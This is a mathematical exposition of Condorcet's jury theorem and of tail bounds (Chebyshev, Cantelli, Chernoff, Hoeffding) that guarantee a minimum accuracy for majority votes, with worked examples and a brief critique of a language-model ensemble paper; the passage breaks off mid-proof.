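# Tail bounds for majority and threshold votes, and the ensemble accuracy they can guarantee

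## Majority voting as a count of correct votes

A majority vote gives the yes-or-no answer that more than half of the voters choose. Juries and committees decide this way, and so do many machine learning ensembles, which are sets of trained classifiers that vote on a label. If each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. The exact gain is a sum with many terms, but several short formulas, called tail bounds, can be used in its place. A tail bound never understates the chance that the majority errs, so it guarantees a minimum accuracy for the majority. This minimum can be well below the true accuracy, and it holds only if the bound's assumptions do.

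The subject goes back to the 1785 *Essai* on applying probability to majority decisions by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker. According to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures*, Condorcet wanted to assure the members of a society that the decisions of its juries and electorates are correct. His central quantity was v, the chance that a single voter judges correctly. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, he held that v matters more than any other feature of a voting system.

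### The model

Suppose a panel of n voters answers a yes-or-no question, where n is odd so that the vote cannot tie. Each voter is correct with probability p, the voter accuracy, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the error rate. The panel's answer is the majority's answer, and panel accuracy is the probability that this answer is correct.

Who voted which way makes no difference to the outcome; only the number of wrong votes does. The panel errs when at least (n+1)/2 votes are wrong. To find the probability of exactly k wrong votes, pick a particular set of k voters. The chance that these k err while the other n − k are right is q^k p^(n−k), because independent probabilities multiply. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to pick the set, so

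Pr(exactly k wrong votes) = C(n, k) q^k p^(n−k).

These probabilities, for k from 0 to n, make up the binomial distribution. The panel's error is the part of it that starts at (n+1)/2:

panel error = the sum of C(n, k) q^k p^(n−k) over k = (n+1)/2, …, n.

With three voters at p = 0.7, the sum has two terms. Exactly two voters err with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and all three err with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong 21.6% of the time and right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for one voter.

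A panel of 21 voters at p = 0.7 does much better. On average, 6.3 of its votes are wrong, and the most likely number is six, with probability about 19%. The panel fails only if 11 or more votes are wrong, and those outcomes have the following probabilities.

| Wrong votes | Ways to choose the wrong voters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 352,716 | 0.01765 |
| 12 | 293,930 | 0.00630 |
| 13 | 203,490 | 0.00187 |
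| 14 | 116,280 | 0.00046 |
| 15 to 21 | 82,160 | 0.00011 |

The total is 0.0264, so the panel's accuracy is 0.974. Two thirds of the error comes from the narrowest wrong majority, eleven wrong votes to ten right ones, and the first two rows account for 91% of it. Machine-learning courses have used this example for decades. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* uses it to explain why ensembles are more accurate than their members, and the University of Washington lecture slide *How voting helps* describes the fall from 0.3 to 0.026 as an order of magnitude improvement.

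If voters are equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand, no rule for combining the votes errs less often than the majority, as Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) prove in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. This is because each vote for "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by p/q, and each vote for "no" divides them by the same factor, which is 7/3 at p = 0.7. A 15–6 split therefore leaves odds of about 2,000 to 1 that the majority is right, while an 11–10 split leaves odds of 7 to 3, the same as after a single vote. The figure of 0.974 is an average over wide and narrow splits.

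### Condorcet's jury theorem

P(n) denotes the accuracy of a panel of n voters. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) states both parts of Condorcet's jury theorem for any p strictly between 1/2 and 1. The first part is that, among odd panel sizes, a larger panel is strictly more accurate than a smaller one. The second is that P(n) tends to 1 as n grows, which follows from the weak law of large numbers because the share of correct votes settles near p in a large panel.

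The first part needs a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a non-trivial piece of combinatorics. Shteingart and colleagues looked for a compact published proof and could not find one, but the argument is short. When two voters join a panel of 2m − 1, the verdict usually stays the same, because two votes cannot overturn a lead of three or more, and they cancel out if they disagree. The verdict changes only when the panel's majority, whether correct or wrong, leads by one vote and both new voters oppose it.

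In one, the original panel was wrong by a single vote, with m − 1 votes right and m wrong, and both newcomers are right. This has probability

C(2m−1, m−1) p^(m−1) q^m × p² = C(2m−1, m) p^(m+1) q^m,

because choosing the m − 1 voters who are right is the same as choosing the m who are wrong. In the other, the original panel was right by a single vote and both newcomers are wrong, which has probability

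C(2m−1, m) p^m q^(m−1) × q² = C(2m−1, m) p^m q^(m+1).

The gain in accuracy is the first probability minus the second. The two have the factor C(2m−1, m)(pq)^m in common, and what remains is p − q, or 2p − 1:

P(2m+1) − P(2m−1) = (2p−1) C(2m−1, m) (pq)^m.

When 1/2 < p < 1, every factor on the right is positive, so accuracy rises at every step. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) bases its proof on the same two events. Shteingart and colleagues write C(n, m−1) instead of C(n, m+1) in one line of their version, but this error does not affect their result.

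With m = 1, the identity gives a gain of (2p−1)pq from one voter to three. At p = 0.7 this is 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084, which raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784, the figure for three voters found above. Accuracy then rises to 0.837 with five voters, 0.874 with seven and 0.901 with nine. The tenth step, from 19 voters to 21, adds only 0.006 and brings accuracy to 0.9736, in agreement with the direct sum.

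The sign of 2p − 1 determines whether adding a pair of voters makes the panel more or less accurate. At p = 1/2, extra voters make no difference. Below 1/2, each additional pair makes the panel less accurate. For example, a panel of 21 voters who are each right 30% of the time is correct only 2.6% of the time.

When each voter's accuracy p is just above 1/2, adding voters improves the majority's accuracy slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accuracy as converging quickly to one even for slightly competent voters, but that depends on what counts as quick. For p close to 1/2, the accuracy of a panel of n voters exceeds 1/2 by roughly (p − 1/2) times the square root of 2n/π. A majority of 21 voters at p = 0.51 is therefore right about 53.7% of the time, and matching the accuracy of 21 voters at p = 0.7 would take about 9,400 voters at p = 0.51.

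### What a guarantee is

The rows of the table above form a tail, which is the probability that a count lands at or beyond some value far from its mean. A tail bound is a formula that is never smaller than the tail. One minus the bound is a guaranteed minimum for the panel's accuracy. The gap between this guarantee and the true accuracy is the slack, and a bound with a lot of slack is called loose, or conservative.

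A geometric series gives an upper bound on the sum for the 21 voters. The first term is 0.01765, the second is 0.357 times the first, and each later term is an even smaller fraction of the one before it. The sum is therefore at most 0.01765 × (1 + 0.357 + 0.357² + …) = 0.01765/(1 − 0.357), or 0.0275, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9725. The true accuracy is 0.9736, about a tenth of a percentage point higher.

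The guarantee never exceeds the panel's true accuracy, so someone who needs a panel that is right at least 95% of the time can accept this one on the strength of 0.9725 without knowing the exact figure. Had the guarantee been 0.93, the panel might still have met the target, but finding out would have required the exact sum or a sharper bound.

When the panel size n and the voters' accuracy p are known, a spreadsheet can add up the binomial sum instantly, so there is no need for a bound. A simpler formula helps when n is unknown. At p = 0.7, the smallest panel that is right at least 99% of the time has 31 voters (29 reach only 0.988), but finding this from the binomial sum means trying one size after another. A different p or target requires a new search, and searching doesn't show how the answer depends on either. The rough bound above doesn't help, because it still contains C(21, 11). A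 bound in which n appears only in a simple exponent or denominator can be solved for n with a line of algebra.

A bound is also useful when voters differ in accuracy. If each voter has a different p, every pattern of right and wrong votes has its own probability, so the terms of the sum no longer group into binomial coefficients. With 21 voters, 1,048,576 patterns produce a wrong majority. A computer can avoid listing them by adding the voters one at a time, but it needs all 21 accuracies. Often only the average is known, and a bound can be computed from that alone.

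In this setting the binomial sum is itself a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, report that among panels with the same size and the same average accuracy, the one whose voters are all equally accurate is the least accurate. In their example, three voters with an accuracy of 0.7 each give a majority accuracy of 0.784. Voters with accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average but are never wrong as a panel, because the two perfect voters outvote the third. The paper attributes the gain entirely to the strong members that an uneven panel must contain to keep up its average, rather than to variety itself.

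Their theorem requires only that the average exceed 1/2, but it must be at least 1/2 + 1/(2n). For example, three voters with accuracies 1, 0.325 and 0.325 average 0.55. The majority is right unless both weak voters err, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.675² = 0.544, lower than the 0.575 of three voters who are each 0.55 accurate. For 21 voters, the average must be at least about 0.524. A panel of 21 that averages 0.7 meets this condition, so it is right at least 97.4% of the time, however its members' accuracies differ.

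Claims about every n can't be proved by computing each case, so they need an inequality with n as a variable. Arrhenius and Markström give one such claim in which voters get worse as the panel grows. Suppose the average accuracy is 1/2 plus n^(−1/4), which is 0.6 for a panel of 10,000 and falls towards 1/2 as n increases. Panel accuracy still tends to 1 because the margin over 1/2, multiplied by the square root of n, grows without limit. Here that product is n^(1/4).

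### What the model assumes

The exact figures and the guarantees rest on the same three assumptions.

The question has one correct answer that does not depend on the vote. For example, a defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jury decides. This is a stronger assumption for elections. Swetz and Barnett explain that Condorcet took the correct choice to be the candidate or law that would best serve the common good, and assumed that voters gave their honest opinion of which one that was.

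The voters are independent, meaning that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes is the product of the individual probabilities. Learning that some voters were right therefore does not change the chances that the others were. Secret ballots do not guarantee independence, since voters who never speak to each other may have seen the same misleading evidence.

The basic model also assumes that p, the probability that a voter is correct, is known. If the value used for p is too high, the guaranteed accuracy will be too high as well. The model uses the same p for every voter. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet also implicitly used the same p for both kinds of mistake, so that a juror is as likely to convict an innocent defendant as to free a guilty one.

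Condorcet knew that real assemblies depart from this model, and Part IV of the *Essai* considers voters who differ in accuracy, influence one another, or act in bad faith. Few English readers will have come across this material, because Keith Baker's translation of Condorcet's preface, which Urken discusses, leaves out all 28 pages that summarise Part IV.

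## What the weak law of large numbers guarantees

The second part of Condorcet's theorem, that accuracy tends to 1, rests on the weak law of large numbers. Let S be the number of correct votes in a panel of n voters, so that S/n is the share of correct votes. By the weak law, for every distance ε > 0, however small,

Pr(|S/n − p| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

With p = 0.7, the share lies between 0.6 and 0.8 about 65% of the time for 21 voters and more than 99% of the time for 201 voters.

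Jacob Bernoulli proved this law in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713). Condorcet knew the book and called it "a work full of genius" in a footnote to the *Essai*, as Seneta (2013) recounts in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*. Bernoulli's law gives one half of the jury theorem, so *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* credits Condorcet with the other half, that accuracy rises with every added pair of voters.

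### Reaching a threshold

For a fixed threshold a, the limiting probability that the share of correct votes is at least a depends on whether a is below or above p.

If a is below p, the panel misses the threshold only when its share of correct votes falls below p by more than p − a. By the weak law with ε = p − a, the chance of that tends to 0 as the panel grows, so the chance of reaching the threshold tends to 1. Setting a = 1/2 gives the limit in Condorcet's theorem.

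If a is above p, the panel reaches the threshold only when its share of correct votes exceeds p by at least a − p. By the weak law, with ε equal to half that gap, the probability of this tends to 0 as the panel grows. A very large panel of voters who are each right 45% of the time therefore almost never produces a correct majority.

When a = p, the weak law doesn't determine the limit, but the central limit theorem does. In a large panel, the deviation of the share from p follows a bell curve centred on zero, so the chance of reaching the threshold tends to 1/2. With p and a both at 0.7, the chance is 0.65 for ten voters and 0.52 for a thousand. Fey (2001) covers all three cases (a below, equal to and above p) in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*. The printed theorem states a limit of 0 for a = p, but this is a slip, since the proof gives 1/2.

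### What the limit leaves open

Panel accuracy tends to 1 as the panel grows, whether p is 0.51 or 0.9, but this limit does not constrain the accuracy of any particular panel. The limit alone would allow accuracy to stay at one half for every panel of up to a million voters. The weak law therefore cannot be used to calculate how large a panel must be to reach a target accuracy, how quickly accuracy improves, or how accurate a panel of 21 is.

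Similarly, Fey's theorem shows that when p exceeds the threshold, every panel larger than some size N outperforms a single voter, but the proof does not give N. In Fey's example, 100 voters with p = 0.673 need a two-thirds majority. Although p is just above two thirds, they reach that majority only about 57% of the time, so a single voter would do better.

Bernoulli's original theorem included a sample size. In his example p is 0.6, and the observed share must lie within 1/50 of p with odds of at least 1,000 to 1. His formula gives about 25,500 observations, while Seneta computes that 6,491 are enough. Later writers, including the historian Isaac Todhunter in 1865, treated the theorem as a statement about the limit alone. Bellare (1999), in *Tail Inequalities*, draws the modern distinction between laws of large numbers, which are qualitative, and tail bounds, which are their quantitative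 counterpart.

The limit also gives reason to doubt the model, because no real electorate is infallible, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading theorems that imply infallibility as "arguments against their own premises".

### The argument applied to language models

Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, use the weak law to argue that a vote among language models should be accurate. Their models label financial headlines as positive, negative or indecisive, and the most common label wins. The proof allows any number k of labels. It assumes that the models err independently, that all have the same chance of being right, which exceeds 1/k, and that every wrong label is equally likely.

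The proof numbers the labels from 1 to k and gives the correct one the number k. If a model is right with probability 1/k + b, the expected value of its label is (k+1)/2 + bk/2, compared with (k+1)/2 for blind guessing. Lefort and colleagues treat a verdict as correct exactly when the average label is above (k+1)/2. By the weak law, the average approaches its expected value as the number of models grows. That value is bk/2 above the threshold, so the probability of a correct verdict tends to 1. They cite the version that Aleksandr Khintchine proved in 1929, which requires only that independent, identically distributed quantities have a finite mean, though Bernoulli's theorem is enough for yes-or-no votes.

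The argument is exact for two labels. The wrong label counts as 1 and the right one as 2, so the average exceeds 1.5 exactly when more than half of the models are right. This equivalence fails for three labels. If three models choose label 2 and two choose the correct label 3, the average is 2.4, above the threshold of 2, but label 2 wins the vote. The error comes from a step that sets the vote counts of all wrong labels equal, when only their expected counts are equal.

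The conclusion still holds because the weak law also applies to each label's share separately. The correct label's share tends to 1/k + b and each wrong label's share to 1/k − b/(k−1), so the correct label wins in the limit. But the theorem does not guarantee any particular accuracy for the few models combined in the paper's experiment.

### A guarantee from the variance

Chebyshev's inequality turns the weak law into a guarantee for a given n. It follows from Markov's inequality, which bounds Pr(U ≥ u) by E/u for any u > 0 when a quantity U is never negative and has mean E. If U reached u more often than that, those cases alone would push its mean above E.

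Let U be the squared distance between the share of correct votes and p. A single vote counts as 1 with probability p and 0 with probability q, so its mean squared distance from p is pq² + qp² = pq. This is its variance. The variances of independent votes add up, which gives S a variance of npq and the share S/n a variance of pq/n. Markov's inequality then yields, for any distance d > 0,

Pr(|S/n − p| ≥ d) ≤ pq/(nd²).

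The right-hand side tends to 0 as n grows, which proves the weak law. The majority errs only if the share of correct votes is below 1/2, at a distance of more than p − 1/2 from p. Therefore, when p > 1/2,

panel error ≤ pq/(n(p − 1/2)²).

Shteingart and colleagues obtain the same bound in the form 4pq/(n(2p−1)²) by counting a right vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1. For 21 voters at p = 0.7, the bound is 0.21/(21 × 0.04) = 0.25, which guarantees an accuracy of 0.75. This is only slightly above one voter's 0.7 and far below the true 0.9736.

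The inequality also covers independent voters who differ in accuracy. If p is their average accuracy and q = 1 − p, their average variance is at most pq, so the same bound holds.

The same reasoning shows that the limit holds for unequal voters if the expected number of correct votes exceeds n/2 by a margin that grows faster than the standard deviation. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, prove that this condition is also necessary, unless more than half of the voters are infallible in every sufficiently large panel.

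### The one-sided version

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a large deviation in either direction, but a panel doesn't err by having too many correct votes. Cantelli's inequality bounds one side only. Let W be the number of wrong votes, with mean nq and variance V = npq, and let D be the distance from the mean to the point where the majority fails. For any b ≥ 0, if W − nq is at least D, then (W − nq + b)² is at least (D + b)². The mean of the first square is V + b², so Markov's inequality gives

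Pr(W − nq ≥ D) ≤ (V + b²)/(D + b)².

The best choice is b = V/D, which reduces the right-hand side to V/(V + D²). Measured to one half, D is n(p − 1/2), and the result is

panel error ≤ pq/(pq + n(p − 1/2)²).

For 21 voters at p = 0.7, this is 0.21/1.05 = 0.20. Measuring to one half makes the bound slightly looser than necessary, because a wrong majority needs 11 votes rather than 10.5. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) states the bound in terms of the whole number of votes. With V = 4.41 and D = 11 − 6.3 = 4.7, the bound falls to 0.166, still about six times the true error of 0.0264.

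### Why each tenfold cut seems to cost ten times the voters

Chebyshev's bound is inversely proportional to n, so ten times as many voters cut it by a factor of ten. At p = 0.7 it is 5.25/n. The table shows the smallest odd panel that meets each target according to the two bounds, with the deviation measured from p to one half, and according to the exact sum.

| Target error | Chebyshev | Cantelli | Exact |
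|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 49 | 9 |
| 1% | 525 | 521 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 5,251 | 5,245 | 55 |

The exact panel grows by only 22 to 24 voters at each step because the true error decays exponentially. Accuracy tends to 1, so a panel's error equals the sum of the gains from all further pairs of voters. The formula for these gains shows that each is less than 4pq times the one before, which is 0.84 times at p = 0.7. Each added pair therefore removes more than 16% of the remaining error, and 28 extra voters always cut it at least tenfold.

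Chebyshev's bound gets looser relative to the true chance as the number of trials grows. The University of Washington's *Tail Bounds Part II* bounds the chance that the number of heads in a run of fair coin tosses is at least 10% away from its mean. For 200 tosses, Chebyshev's bound is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.179. For 800 tosses, the bound is 0.125 and the true chance is about 0.005. In Bernoulli's example, Chebyshev's inequality requires 600,600 observations, more than 90 times the 6,491 that are enough.

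In *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023) prove that exponential decay also holds when independent voters choose among several labels instead of answering yes or no, under conditions on how often they pick each label.

### Votes that are independent only in pairs

Chebyshev's and Cantelli's bounds are weak partly because they assume so little. The derivation used independence only to add the variances. The variance of a sum depends only on the variance of each vote and the covariance of each pair, so it is enough that every pair of votes is uncorrelated, as Bellare proves. For votes that are either right or wrong, being uncorrelated is the same as being pairwise independent, meaning that learning that one voter is right does not change the chance that any other voter is right. Learning about two voters may still change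 the chance that a third is right.

Three voters with p = 0.7 can illustrate this. In panel A below, any given pair of voters is wrong together with probability 0.09, but all three never are. In panel B, either all three are wrong or at most one is. In both panels, the wrong voters are chosen at random.

| Wrong votes | Fully independent | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
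| 1 | 0.441 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Majority error | 0.216 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

In all three panels, each voter is wrong with probability 0.3 and each pair is wrong together with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the votes are pairwise independent. They are not fully independent in panels A and B, because when two voters are wrong, the third is always right in panel A and always wrong in panel B. Cantelli's bound on the probability of at least two wrong votes is 0.34 for all three panels.

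These panels also contradict a corollary in the sentiment paper. Lefort and colleagues infer from their theorem that, without independence, a majority should not outperform its best member. Panel A is right 73% of the time and Panel B 91%, although no member of either is right more than 70% of the time.

The Russian mathematician P. A. Nekrasov noticed in 1902 that pairwise independence is enough for the weak law. According to Seneta, Nekrasov also thought it was necessary. Andrey Markov disagreed, and in 1906 he constructed the first Markov chain, a sequence of dependent quantities that still obeys the law. The law holds whenever the variance of the share tends to 0, which is also true for some correlated votes.

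Pairwise independence cannot guarantee much more than Cantelli's bound does. Ramachandra and Natarajan derive the largest possible majority error for pairwise independent voters of equal accuracy. For 21 voters at p = 0.7 it is 0.16, close to Cantelli's 0.166. A panel reaches this maximum if five votes are wrong with probability 0.50, six with probability 0.34 and eleven with probability 0.16, with the wrong voters chosen at random. Exponential bounds need more than pairwise independence, since the largest possible error for 201 such voters is about 2.5%, whereas fully independent voters would err less than twice in a billion votes.

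## The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds

If the voters are fully independent, the majority's error cannot come close to Cantelli's bound, and it has an upper bound that falls exponentially with n. The statistician Herman Chernoff published this exponential bound in 1952. The usual proof uses moment generating functions, but in 1979 the mathematician Vašek Chvátal gave one that needs only the binomial theorem. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) includes it among the five. The same bound holds for panels drawn without replacement from a finite pool, a result that *Elementary Tail Bounds on the Hypergeometric Distribution* (Mannalath, Zapatero and Curty, 2025) credits to Chvátal and the statistician Wassily Hoeffding.

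### Chvátal's counting argument

Let W be the number of wrong votes and k the number at which the panel fails, which is 11 for a majority vote of 21. The chance of failure is a sum that starts at k:

Pr(W ≥ k) = the sum of C(n, i) q^i p^(n−i) over i = k, …, n.

This sum has no short formula. If it started at i = 0, the binomial theorem would apply, because the sum of C(n, i) x^i y^(n−i) over i from 0 to n is (x + y)^n. Chvátal gets from this sum to one that starts at i = 0 in two steps, neither of which can make the total smaller.

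First, we choose any τ ≥ 1 and multiply the i-th term by τ^(i−k). Each multiplier is at least 1 because i ≥ k throughout the sum.

Next, we add the missing terms, from i = 0 to i = k − 1, with the same multiplier τ^(i−k). The multiplier is at most 1 for these terms, so it does not increase them, but they are still positive.

The sum now runs from 0 to n. Taking out the common factor τ^(−k) and attaching τ^i to q^i leaves the sum of C(n, i) (qτ)^i p^(n−i), and the binomial theorem gives

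Pr(W ≥ k) ≤ (p + qτ)^n / τ^k for every τ ≥ 1.

The table illustrates the steps for three voters at p = 0.7. Their majority fails when at least k = 2 of them are wrong, which happens with probability 0.216. The last two columns show the terms multiplied by τ^(i−2), for two choices of τ.

| Wrong votes (i) | Probability | With τ = 2 | With τ = 14/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3430 | 0.0858 | 0.0158 |
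| 1 | 0.4410 | 0.2205 | 0.0945 |
| 2 | 0.1890 | 0.1890 | 0.1890 |
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0540 | 0.1260 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5493 | 0.4253 |

Each sum is a valid upper bound on 0.216. A larger τ shrinks the unwanted terms in the first two rows but inflates the last row, so the best τ is a compromise. To find it, set the derivative of n ln(p + qτ) − k ln τ to zero. This gives nq/(p + qτ) = k/τ, and therefore

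τ = kp/((n − k)q).

For the three voters this is 14/3, the value in the last column. The formula gives a τ of at least 1 exactly when k is at least nq, the average number of wrong votes, so the argument works only for a threshold above the average.

Dividing the entries in the last column by their sum gives 1/27, 6/27, 12/27 and 8/27, which are the binomial probabilities for three voters who each err two thirds of the time. Such voters cast two wrong votes on average, so the best τ reweights the real panel's distribution into one whose mean is k, the number of wrong votes at which the panel fails. The bound equals the real panel's probability of exactly k wrong votes divided by the probability of k wrong votes under the reweighted distribution.

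### The exponent

Write a = k/n for the share of wrong votes at which the panel fails. With the best τ, p + qτ equals p/(1 − a), and the bound becomes

[(q/a)^a (p/(1−a))^(1−a)]^n = exp(−n D(a||q)),

where

D(a||q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

This is the Chernoff bound. D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the shares a and q. It is zero when a = q and grows as a moves away from q. Mulzer explains that in information theory it measures the efficiency lost by encoding data from one distribution with a code that is optimal for another. Here it sets how fast the chance of a share a of wrong votes shrinks with each extra voter. Counting correct votes instead gives the same value, because D(a||q) = D(1 − a||p).

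The usual proof reaches the same expression through Markov's inequality. For τ > 1, τ^W is never negative, and W ≥ k exactly when τ^W ≥ τ^k. Each vote contributes a factor of τ with probability q and 1 with probability p, so its mean factor is p + qτ. Because the votes are independent, the mean of τ^W is the product of these means, (p + qτ)^n. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that W ≥ k by (p + qτ)^n/τ^k. In textbooks, τ is written as e^λ, and the mean of e^(λW) is called the moment generating function.

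Chebyshev's bound needed only pairs of votes to be independent, but the exponential bound needs the stronger condition that the expectation of the product over all the votes factors.

### The bound for a majority

A wrong majority has a share of wrong votes above one half, so a = 1/2 is a safe threshold. The relative entropy is then

D(1/2||p) = ½ ln(1/(2p)) + ½ ln(1/(2q)) = −½ ln(4pq),

and the Chernoff bound takes its simplest form:

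panel error ≤ (4pq)^(n/2).

For 21 voters at p = 0.7, the Chernoff bound on the majority's error is 0.84^10.5 = 0.160, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.840. The exact accuracy is 0.9736. Each extra pair of voters multiplies the bound by 4pq, here 0.84, and the ratio between successive gains in the exact accuracy is also at most 4pq.

At this size, the exponential bound is only slightly smaller than Cantelli's, which is 0.20 when the deviation is measured to one half. With 201 voters, the Chernoff bound is about 2.5 in 100 million, while a majority vote of pairwise independent voters can err about 2.5% of the time.

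As with Cantelli's bound, counting whole votes gives a tighter bound. With k = 11, the best τ is 2.57 and the bound falls to 0.102, but the resulting formula is harder to solve for n.

Another of Mulzer's five proofs, which he calls the encoding argument, shows why the majority formula is so simple. Compare the real voters with voters who toss fair coins. A particular pattern with i wrong votes has probability q^i p^(n−i) for the real voters and 2^(−n) for the coin-tossers. If at least half of the votes are wrong and p is above 1/2, the coin-tossers are more likely to produce the pattern, by a factor of at least (4pq)^(−n/2). So

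panel error ≤ (4pq)^(n/2) × (the chance that coin-tossers reach a wrong majority).

In the general proof, Mulzer bounds the last factor by 1. For a majority with n odd, that factor is exactly one half, which lowers the bound for 21 voters to 0.080. Halving the bound does not change how fast it falls with n.

No other bound of the form c^n can fall faster. Janson (2016), in *Large Deviation Inequalities for Sums of Indicator Variables*, notes that Chernoff also proved that the exponent is sharp in the limit of large n. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, state that for voters of equal accuracy, the n-th root of the majority's error tends to 2√(pq). At p = 0.7 the limit is 0.917, so any formula c^n with a smaller c would eventually drop below the true error. The remaining gap between 0.160 and 0.0264 must therefore come from factors that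 change more slowly than exponentially.

### The Hoeffding bound and the panel-size rule

The relative entropy is awkward to handle by hand, and a simpler expression can replace it. As a function of a, D(a||p) is zero at a = p, and so is its slope. Its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4 because a(1 − a) never exceeds 1/4. A function that starts with zero value and zero slope and has a second derivative of at least 4 lies on or above the parabola 2(a − p)². Hence

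D(a||p) ≥ 2(a − p)².

Putting the smaller exponent into the Chernoff bound gives the Hoeffding bound, exp(−2n(p − a)²). For a majority,

panel error ≤ exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

For a majority vote, the bound (4pq)^(n/2) is at most exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²), because 4pq = 1 − 4(p − 1/2)² and 1 − x is never more than e^(−x).

For 21 voters at p = 0.7, the Hoeffding bound is e^(−1.68) = 0.186, and the Chernoff bound is 0.160. The Hoeffding bound is only slightly looser when voters are moderately reliable. At p = 0.55 the exponents per voter are 0.00500 for Hoeffding and 0.00503 for Chernoff, and at p = 0.7 they are 0.080 and 0.087. The Hoeffding bound is much looser for very good voters. At p = 0.9 the exponents are 0.32 and 0.51, and at p = 1 the Hoeffding bound is still exp(−n/2), although the panel cannot err.

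In exchange, the Hoeffding bound is easy to solve for any of its quantities. If the panel's error must be at most δ, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2(p − 1/2)²).

The Chernoff bound gives a slightly better rule, n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(4pq)). The table lists the smallest odd panel size at p = 0.7 under Cantelli's bound, both exponential bounds, and the exact sum.

| Target error | Cantelli | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact |
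|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 29 | 27 | 9 |
| 1% | 521 | 59 | 53 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 5,245 | 87 | 81 | 55 |

Under the Hoeffding rule, each tenfold cut in error requires about 29 more voters, whatever the starting error. Under the exact sum, it requires 22 to 24 more. The exponential bounds overestimate the number of voters needed, but the excess no longer multiplies with each tenfold cut.

The panel size the rule requires is proportional to the inverse square of the margin p − 1/2, so halving the margin quadruples the panel. For a 1% error, it requires 59 voters at p = 0.7, 231 at 0.6 and 923 at 0.55.

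Solving the bound for p gives a voter accuracy that guarantees a chosen error. A panel of 21 has an error of at most 5% if p is at least 1/2 + √(ln 20/42), or about 0.767. This accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, since the true error is already 2.6% at p = 0.7.

Arrhenius and Markström use Hoeffding's inequality, with weaker constants than the ones here, to prove their result about voters whose average accuracy falls as the panel grows. If the average accuracy p is 1/2 + n^(−1/4), the exponent 2n(p − 1/2)² equals 2√n. With 10,000 voters, p is 0.6 and the error is below e^(−200).

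### Voters of unequal accuracy

Suppose the voters are independent but voter j errs with its own probability q_j. The mean of τ^W is then the product of the n factors 1 − q_j + q_jτ. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so this product is at most the n-th power of the factors' average. That average is p + qτ, where q is now the average error rate and p = 1 − q is the average accuracy. The remaining steps are the same as before, so the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds hold for unequal voters with p as their average accuracy. Janson uses Jensen's inequality for the same step.

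A panel of 21 that averages 0.7 therefore errs at most 16.0% of the time, however its members' accuracies differ.

Hoeffding's 1963 theorem, as stated in *Bounded size bias coupling* (2013), extends to independent quantities with any values between 0 and 1, and its bound depends on them only through the mean of their sum. Each voter could, for example, report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, with the panel following the average.

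Janson points out that the Chernoff exponent, which depends on the voters' accuracies only through their average, is generally not sharp for unequal voters, because the variance of W can be much smaller than npq. Bennett's inequality uses the variance V directly. If D is the distance from the mean to the failure threshold and u = D/V, the error is at most exp(−V((1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u)). For example, a panel of ten voters who are always right and eleven who are each right 42.7% of the time again has an average accuracy of 0.7, but its variance is 2.69 instead of 4.41. Bennett's bound for this panel is 0.102, compared with 0.160 from Chernoff.

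### When the binomial sum is itself a bound

The exact binomial error is also an upper bound when voters have unequal accuracies, as long as their average accuracy is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n). This follows from a theorem in Hoeffding's *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956). For a fixed mean number of successes, and whole numbers b at or below the mean and c at or above it, the probability that the number of successes lies between b and c is smallest when all the trials have the same chance of success.

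For a majority vote, let S be the number of correct votes and take b = (n+1)/2 and c = n. The probability in the theorem is then the panel's accuracy. The theorem applies if the mean number of correct votes is at least (n+1)/2, and this condition gives the minimum average.

A short argument proves, without the full theorem, that a panel of 21 voters with an average accuracy of 0.7 is least accurate when all its voters are equally accurate. We take two voters with accuracies r and s and replace both accuracies with their average. These two votes can affect the outcome only if the other 19 voters split ten to nine.

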